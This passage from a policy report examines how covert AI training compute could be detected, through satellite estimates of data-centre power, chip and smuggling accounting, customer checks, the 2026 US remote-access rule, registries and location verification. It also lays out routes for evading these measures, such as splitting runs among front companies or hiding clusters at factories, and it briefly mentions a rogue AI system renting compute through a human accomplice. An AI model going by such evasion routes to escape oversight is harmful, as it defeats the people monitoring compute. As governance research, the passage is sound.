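The next step needs a type of chip, which Epoch AI usually infers from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. Google mostly installs its own TPUs, but Nvidia's GB200 racks have fuller public specifications and make an easier illustration. Each chip in such a rack, with its share of the server and network, needs about 2.1 kW and does the work of 2.5 H100s:

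191 MW ÷ 2.1 kW ≈ 91,000 chips
91,000 × 2.5 ≈ 230,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI gives 824 MW and 1.02 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which is almost the same ratio.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Omaha building, that gives a range of 137–268 MW, or roughly 160,000–320,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Nvidia's. A permit for the building states a water flow that converts to 212 MW of cooling, within 1% of the estimate. But Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and it tuned the model on its reference data, so its errors might be larger for a secret site.

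Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Estimates of computing power also depend on the type of chip. At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a Huawei site in China, the same 191 MW would support only about 91,000 H100-equivalents.

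Comparing several independent sources can narrow the range of estimates for a site's power. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the six came from direct reports of the site's capacity, which the owner of a secret site would not publish.

### What the database misses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the hub covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A year later it covered 96 sites in several countries. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of that power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

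The 96 sites have 15.1 GW of computing equipment. If the rest of the world's AI hardware uses power about as efficiently as these sites do, the database is missing about 18 GW, with an interval of 4 to 35 GW. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

But Epoch AI says sites under 100 MW are easier to miss, and 40 MW is enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Two cooling towers like the seven in Omaha could remove 40 MW of heat, and many factories also have cooling towers.

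Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. About 45,000 second-generation Trainium chips would match 29,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but a covert operator could spread its chips out.

A converted factory is harder to spot than a new building because it already has a roof, a road and often a substation, so there is no freshly cleared land for an analyst to find. xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis. A project can also be spread across several different kinds of building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's description of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as a combination of weatherproof tents, rented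 space and Meta's own data centres. Epoch AI needed land-use maps and gas-turbine permits as well as images to estimate the site's size.

The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI's researchers mostly follow up sites that somebody has already mentioned. A search for a secret site would have to begin without a name or an address. The closest thing to a blind discovery they describe was in New Albany, Ohio, where they found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's, but these were in a business park where one would expect data centres. A fairer test would give analysts images of a large region with a known number of unannounced sites and see how many they found.

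Even when analysts find a site, they may not know who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* infers that the tenants of several large sites in Malaysia and Indonesia are Chinese, partly from financial information that satellite images could not provide. DayOne, which runs the two largest Malaysian sites, gets 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform.

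### A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's method relies heavily on American permits, so its study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a useful test in a less open country. *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) uses satellite images to date the opening of each building.

| Image | What the analysts saw | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, some fans turning | 42 MW, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
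| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, some fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW, 41,000 H100-equivalents |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, some fans turning | 170 MW, 81,000 H100-equivalents |

A turning fan leaves coloured traces in an image because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Analysts can therefore tell whether installed equipment is running. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers, but the analysts saw a crane over the building and no water vapour above the towers, so they did not yet count it as fully operational.

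Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two checks on Epoch AI's estimate that a site's four buildings, one of them not yet running, would draw 286 MW. The substation can supply 304 MW, 6% more than the estimate, and the backup generators can supply 230 MW, 20% less. The figures agree well, given that the site's owner supplied none of them.

The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to infer that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district, which gives about 81,000 H100-equivalents in the three running buildings. The total would be about 107,000 if every rack were full and about 53,000 if only half were.

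Horinger shows that foreign analysts can measure a large Chinese site, but nobody had tried to hide this one. Officials held a ceremony when construction began in October 2023, and Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023) reported that the wider cluster had room for about 950,000 servers. Analysts also relied partly on a local government announcement for the date when the fourth building would open.

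The timeline also has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, which is long enough for two 100-day training runs to start and finish. More frequent images would have helped to detect such runs only if the runs had required new construction, because the images show buildings and not workloads.

### Counting the chips that remain

Investigators who can't find the building can look for the hardware instead:

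unexplained chips = chips made and sold − chips in known hands

The first term is easier to estimate because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. They often don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The second term depends on what buyers disclose.

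According to Epoch AI figures reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips have no known owner. A cluster of 29,000 chips is 0.14% of the 20.2 million. To notice that it was missing, analysts would have to know both sales and ownership to within about 0.14%.

Estimates of chip stocks are far too imprecise to reveal a hidden cluster of 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction, made because Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been properly subtracted from the "Other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, enough for 34 such clusters. New production adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so a 1.5% error in that figure would be as large as the cluster.

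Counting one country's chips is no more precise. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and machines rented abroad, and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents as of April 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The second part starts instead from the computation that Chinese AI services and training need, and also gets 2.8 million.

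The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the second estimate depends on an uncertain assumption. It divides a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents by the share of all chips in use at any moment, which the author assumes is 20%, though he considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The number of chips exported legally is also uncertain. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says that the US government approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but that it is unclear how many were shipped. A US official said in July that very few had been.

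### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chips that reach China in breach of US export controls are the best studied of the chips that remain unaccounted for. The available estimates cover different periods and use different units.

| Estimate by | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Extrapolation from known cases |
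| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | | Simulation similar to the CNAS one |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases, adjusted for undetected ones |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to November 2026 | Over 1.5 GW of hardware | | Model of production and destinations |

The range from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes from *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). CNAS cautions that the model gives a distribution of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases.

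Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. That is close to the bottom of its range for total smuggled computing power, so its higher estimates depend on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Investigators and journalists have traced about 45% of the total if the median estimate is right, and 19% if the upper end is right. Nobody has measured this share directly, and some of the equipment in the known cases may never have reached China.

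SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has not published the number of chips behind its 1.5 GW figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* divides that figure by the power rating of the chip alone to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. If the 1.5 GW includes servers and networking, there would be roughly half as many chips.

Trade statistics offer another way to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap equals the price of about 91,000 H100s. But two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods that pass through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

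Individual shipping documents reveal far less. The non-profit C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That is less than a thousandth of what the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would cost at the same price per chip.

Nvidia disputes that the smuggling matters much. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* said that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of its controlled products, "a drop in the bucket". But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, still enough for 22 clusters of 29,000.

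Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is between its two figures for Colossus 2, 1.11 million and 1.475 million. Chip accounting alone therefore could not rule out a secret cluster about as large as the biggest known data centre. Such a cluster would need over a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide from satellites if it were all in one place, but the same chips spread across 45 buildings would be much harder to find.

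### What experts expect of a secret national project

Unlike a company, a government can keep permits out of public records, order its power company to keep quiet, and punish employees who talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked how rival states could check one another's compliance with AI rules when one is determined to cheat. They drew on 18 expert interviews and published research, and considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

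One paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These work best on data centres that a country has declared. To find an undeclared one, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on the other three methods: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

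Baker and colleagues regard these last three as the most readily available, because they need no new technology, but say it is unclear how well each would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie successfully. The researchers consider satellite images and open-source information less robust still, and treat them as supplements. RAND, the research institute where several of them work, released the study as a working paper before formal peer review. The study's summary gives no probability that a secret project would be discovered.

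Any such probability would be a judgment, since nobody knows how many secret national AI projects there have been. Combining judgments also requires care. Suppose an expert thinks that intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews each have a 40% chance of exposing a project within a year. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%

But the same government is trying to defeat all three methods. Suppose half of governments vet and isolate their staff so well that each method has only a 10% chance of working, while the other half are careless and each method has a 70% chance. The average for each method is still 40%, but the chance that at least one works falls to 62%. Against the careful governments, which are the most likely to attempt a secret project, it is only 27%.

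US prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted $510 million of Nvidia-powered servers to China and used dummy servers to deceive American inspectors, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. The smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often left such checks to local salespeople, who had a reason to keep selling. International inspectors should have fewer conflicts of interest, but a well-made dummy could deceive them too unless they switched the machines on.

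Detection can also depend on luck. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese authorities investigating drug smuggling discovered an alleged scheme to export 130 servers, 74 of which reached China.

Collecting intelligence over computer networks can expose hardware without revealing its location. Tom's Hardware reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted B300 chips on China Telecom's network because Nvidia's monitoring software was accessible from outside. Lava could not say where the chips physically were. A state that wanted to hide a training cluster would presumably disconnect it from outside networks or at least protect it with a password.

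### Hiding behind a factory's power supply

When Epoch AI launched the database, it argued that large data centres are discoverable because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. This is convincing for the largest sites. Removing a gigawatt of heat would take more than 30 towers like those in Omaha, and Epoch AI found that building to that scale took between one and 3.6 years. An analyst with free satellite images could see the cleared land long before any chips arrived.

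A state might avoid detection by putting a data centre where a heavy power supply already exists. A large aluminium smelter draws several hundred megawatts continuously. An extra 40 MW would add perhaps a tenth to its consumption, and an observer would expect to see a substation at a smelter. Old production halls could house the machines without new construction. The operator could also leave out most of the backup generators, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut.

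The heat remains, but it doesn't have to leave through cooling towers. If river water takes it away and warms by 10°C, the flow needed is

40,000 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per °C × 10°C) ≈ 950 kg of water per second

or about one cubic metre per second. An infrared camera might pick up the warm water, but many factories and power stations discharge warm water as well.

Hiding a gigawatt data centre this way is much harder. It would need about 24 cubic metres of water per second and more electricity than most smelters use, so the smelter would probably have to stop production. Customers would notice that metal deliveries had stopped, and satellite images could show that ore was no longer arriving. The claim that frontier-scale sites can't be hidden is therefore strong for the largest data centres of 2026, but weak if it covers any site that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run. The distinction will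 matter more over time, because the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed capability.

A state that wanted to match the leading developers in secret could divide a gigawatt of computing among 25 factories. If each site had a 95% chance of staying hidden and the risks were independent, all 25 would stay hidden only 28% of the time, and investigators who found one would know what to look for elsewhere. The project would also need about 725,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. A country that makes its own chips would not have to smuggle them, but China would still need to divert about a quarter of all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated it had in April 2026. Companies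 left without chips would have reason to ask where they had gone.

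## Customer checks and compute-monitoring rules compared

Analysts who look for data centres from outside depend on what the owners leave visible. A government can instead require the companies that sell or rent chips to find out who uses them. The United States has tried several versions of this requirement since 2021, and one has been in force since 19 November 2026.

### The 2023 plan for customer checks

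In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose a detailed scheme of customer checks modelled on the duties of US banks. The checks would begin at a threshold of total computation, initially about what the leading models of 2023 needed. GPT-4, one of their examples, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, which 5,800 H100s could perform in 100 days at 40% of peak performance. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold. A customer that reached it without completing the checks would lose access.

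To pass, a company would have to supply its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and give each one's nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider would compare these details with official registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.

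After that, the provider would keep records and watch for changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs, or signs of training from a customer that said it only ran finished models. The provider would report to the government only the minority of customers that fit a high-risk profile, for example because they are on a sanctions list, cannot explain where their money comes from, or send a lot of data to a country of concern. The regulator could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

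Egan and Heim see this power as the main advantage over controls on chip sales, because a government cannot take back a chip after allowing its export. They also want real penalties. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

The plan does much less about inference, which is outside its scope. A customer with 760 H100s could run thousands of agents on a finished model, yet the provider's count would take about two years to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

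### What became of the earlier US proposals

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American machines anonymously. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the idea to AI. It also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s, so a cluster of 29,000 could have completed a reportable training run while staying below the threshold for reporting clusters.

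The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify their procedures each year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

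Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but not his own 2021 order, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules on identity checks. As far as the public record shows, the department has never issued a final rule. US sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and companies, but no general rule requires a cloud provider to find out who ultimately owns a customer that rents a large cluster in the United States.

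### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers advanced chips sent to foreign data centres. A supplier needs a licence to send them if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, Russia and Iran are under embargo, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Cambodia, Haiti and Iraq are too. The agency will decide applications case by case.

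The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across linked ones. The three Southeast Asian cases involving Chinese companies would all have exceeded it. The rental of 300 servers in Malaysia was about three times the limit if each server held eight H100s. INF Tech's 32 racks come to nearly eight times the limit, and Apex's order from Megaspeed to about a hundred times.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not make clear whether an operator must combine the access it gives to separate restricted customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would together have about 14 million TPP, so their provider would need a licence only if their access had to be combined. Conversely, one Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and run copies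 of a finished model on them. It would have almost three times the limit in total, but each operator would stay below it.

The rule also covers a data centre's indirect customers. A Singaporean company may rent the machines and use them to train a model for a Chinese company, take part in such training, or supply a Chinese company with a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that all three count as computing for the Chinese company if the supplier knows about them. Operators may need to rewrite their contracts to get this information, because an ordinary rental agreement doesn't require a tenant to name its clients.

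Jones Day points out that "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also requires the supplier to ask, before shipping, how the data centre checks its customers and whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of them. The supplier must keep records of the answers and warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships.

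This reverses the usual incentive, since a supplier gains nothing by staying ignorant. But a customer's answers can be complete but false, and the supplier still wants the sale. Unlike banks' suspicious-activity reports, most of the records stay with the companies, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would usually have to ask for a supplier's file.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The period is long enough for a customer who started a 100-day training run on publication day to complete nine-tenths of it. After the deadline, an unlicensed data centre faces "future export restrictions", which matter most to an operator that plans to buy more chips.

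The licence requirement does not apply to systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as those that make recommendations in a shopping or video app. The exporter has to report the arrangement, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This exemption could be hard to police because recommendation systems are also AI models that need training, and the 2026 experiments tested whether a detector could recognise training, not whether it could tell a recommender from a language model.

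The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

### Whether the agency has the power

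The legal authority is disputed because export law covers goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security itself had advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, and critics can ask why the agency supported it if, as the agency now claims, it already had that power.

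The agency calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". This argument is fairly persuasive for new shipments, because the licence applies to a physical chip crossing a border and the agency has long made such licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods. It is weaker for machines already installed, because the rule treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer" even if the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale also note that the 90-day provision does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. If a court accepted the agency's argument only for new shipments, suppliers would still have to ask questions before a sale, but existing data centres could keep their Chinese customers.

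The legal status of past rentals is also disputed. In May 2026 the agency confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement follows Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the November rule, the agency goes further, claiming that the requirement already applied when such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban.

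The one-half threshold probably explains Nvidia's instruction that 51% of an operator's business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could now follow that instruction and still exceed the new limit. With 10,000 H100s, it could rent 4,900 to a Chinese company, which is more than six times the limit.

The rule's political support is also uncertain. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

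### Reports, registries and signed readings

Customer checks produce a name and a stated purpose. Other proposals would give the authorities figures to compare with them.

**Reports of large workloads.** The European and Californian thresholds place duties on the developer, and a developer that wants secrecy will not report itself. A report from the cloud provider would be independent evidence. If a developer declared runs totalling 10^25 FLOP but its providers billed it for enough chip-hours to perform 10^26, the authority could ask how the rest was used. This comparison would require all the developer's providers to report in the same way, and no system for that exists.

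**Chip registries.** A registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and every later sale. Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sold 300 of them. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

If the owner has 100,000 chips and the same 300 are missing, a sample of 100 would reveal the fraud only 26% of the time. Inspectors would need to check about 1,000 chips to get back to a 95% chance.

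No country is known to run a full registry of this kind, though parts of one are appearing. The monthly US reports contain detailed product information about chips sent to American-owned companies in five countries. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These two figures could be checked against each other. A site that declares 10,000 busy H100s should draw about 14 MW, so a reading of 5 MW would suggest that many of the chips are idle or elsewhere. A registry started now would also have to cover chips already sold, and owners with something to hide would be the least likely to register theirs.

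To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, from which a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer unless someone has extracted the key.

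The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips before export. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers. Location verification addresses smuggling but not remote use, because a chip in Malaysia would report its correct location even while rented to a client in Shanghai.

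**Attested readings.** A chip could sign measurements of its own activity in the same way, though today's chips don't. A provider estimating total FLOP could then use a signed count of operations in place of most of its assumptions about speed. The readings would cover only chips whose owners take part, so a regulator would need a registry of chips to know whether any were missing.

**Inspections.** US checks on foreign data centres, such as the visits to Megaspeed, depend on the host's cooperation, and dummy servers can defeat them. Inspections by an international body, like those for nuclear material, have been proposed only in research papers.

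### The measures against the four routes

The table shows what each measure could reveal about a covert actor and what it would miss. "Partial" means some government or company already does part of what the measure requires.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Renting | Hijacking | Hidden hardware | Misuse of declared hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks as proposed in 2023 | Design | Owner and stated purpose of large customers; misses convincing front companies | Nothing, because the account is the victim's | Nothing | Little, unless the checks cover a company's own machines |
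| November 2026 rule | In force outside the US | Chinese and other restricted customers; misses all others | Nothing | Some purchases in high-risk countries; misses chips already smuggled | A new restricted customer; misses the owner's own secret work |
| Provider reports of large workloads | Design | Total computation, if providers can match the customer | Perhaps a sudden rise on the victim's account | Nothing | Little, if the developer is its own provider |
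| Chip registry | Partial | The chips' owner but not the tenant | Nothing | Missing chips; misses those sold before it began | How many chips there are, but not what they do |
| Location verification | Pending bill, optional software | Nothing | Nothing | Chips moved far away; misses short moves, and an offline chip only goes silent | Nothing |
| Attested readings | Design | The kind and amount of work, but not for whom | Unexpected work on the victim's machines | Nothing | Work beyond what the owner declared |
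| Inspections | Partial | Little without the tenants' records | Nothing | Only sites that inspectors know about | Missing or dummy machines; misses work done between visits |

The hijacking column is nearly empty because every measure that relies on identity leads to an innocent customer. The account's owner remains the best defence against hijacking. Most measures in the table would also miss an AI system working inside its developer's own data centre, because the chips are registered, in the right place and held by a known company.

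The renting column has the most entries, but a covert renter could still go undetected. A 10^25 FLOP run on 2,900 H100s could be split among five front companies with clean European owners, each renting 580 chips from a different provider. Each company's share would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of a customer-check threshold set at GPT-4's level. Each would have about 9 million TPP, and the November rule would not apply to European owners anyway. The chips would be registered and where they should be. Signed readings would show training, which all five companies openly say they do. The run would be discovered only if someone noticed that the five companies exchange data, or found the person behind them. If the same customer rented all 2,900 chips from one provider for 200 days, it would reach the threshold and have to identify its owners.

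### Objections and replies

The designers have taken privacy more seriously than any other objection. Egan and Heim rely on chip-hours and the type of cluster, which providers need for billing and delivery, so nobody has to read a customer's code or data. They suggest that providers share information through private set intersection, which lets two companies compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. These measures protect customers' code and data well but are less effective at protecting people. The suggested high-risk profile includes directors who currently have posts at research institutions in a country of concern, so an innocent company could end up in a government file because of whom it employs.

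Cloud providers would have far fewer customers to check than banks do, so their costs should be much lower. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. If 1,000 cloud customers crossed the threshold and each check cost $50,000, the total would be $50 million, about a quarter of the rent for a single 10^26 FLOP run. The November rule spreads the cost more widely, because an operator has to ask every customer to find out which ones have Chinese parent companies.

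Chip makers had made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required export licences worldwide. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally abolished it. Yet according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the old rule would have let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. That is more than twice the new limit, though the two are only loosely comparable because the old allowance counted purchases and the new limit counts the capacity that restricted customers can use.

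If one country imposes checks, customers who dislike them may rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim thought this a serious risk for a purely American scheme and wanted an international body to align standards. The November rule instead applies to the chips wherever they are. A Chinese company that moves from a Malaysian provider to a Brazilian one is still using hardware subject to US law, and the agency threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. This will work for as long as the customer needs American technology, but Huawei's chips are an alternative, and Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on cloud access would push China towards its own technology. Because the rule applies to exports, however, it does not stop a restricted company from renting the same chips inside the United States.

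False identities are harder to counter. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would expose shell companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from it. An owner can also evade the 25% ownership test by using five nominees with 20% each, which leaves the provider to work out who really controls the company. Egan and Heim's better suggestion is for a government team to investigate large customers itself, which is realistic because there are so few. An investigator can visit an office, interview the supposed engineers and ask a bank about the source of funds. A well-financed state could still build a company that passes, with real staff who believe in its business. The checks would be more effective against an AI system acting alone, which would need a human accomplice to pose as the owner. Egan and Heim mention such systems only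 in a footnote, where they say that providers should make sure each customer is a legitimate legal entity.

The 12 million TPP limit is also becoming outdated, as any fixed threshold will. It corresponds to about 300 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, or just over four racks, so ordinary customers will cross it more often as they replace old hardware. Better training methods also make a cluster just below the limit more capable every year.

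Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly and raise or lower it as needed, since society may also get better at handling a given capability. Each reduction means more customers to check. The November rule lets the agency be more selective by informing a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence because, as National Law Review put it, there is an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up in a prohibited use. The agency must first suspect the customer, but it doesn't have to prove that the customer is above the limit.
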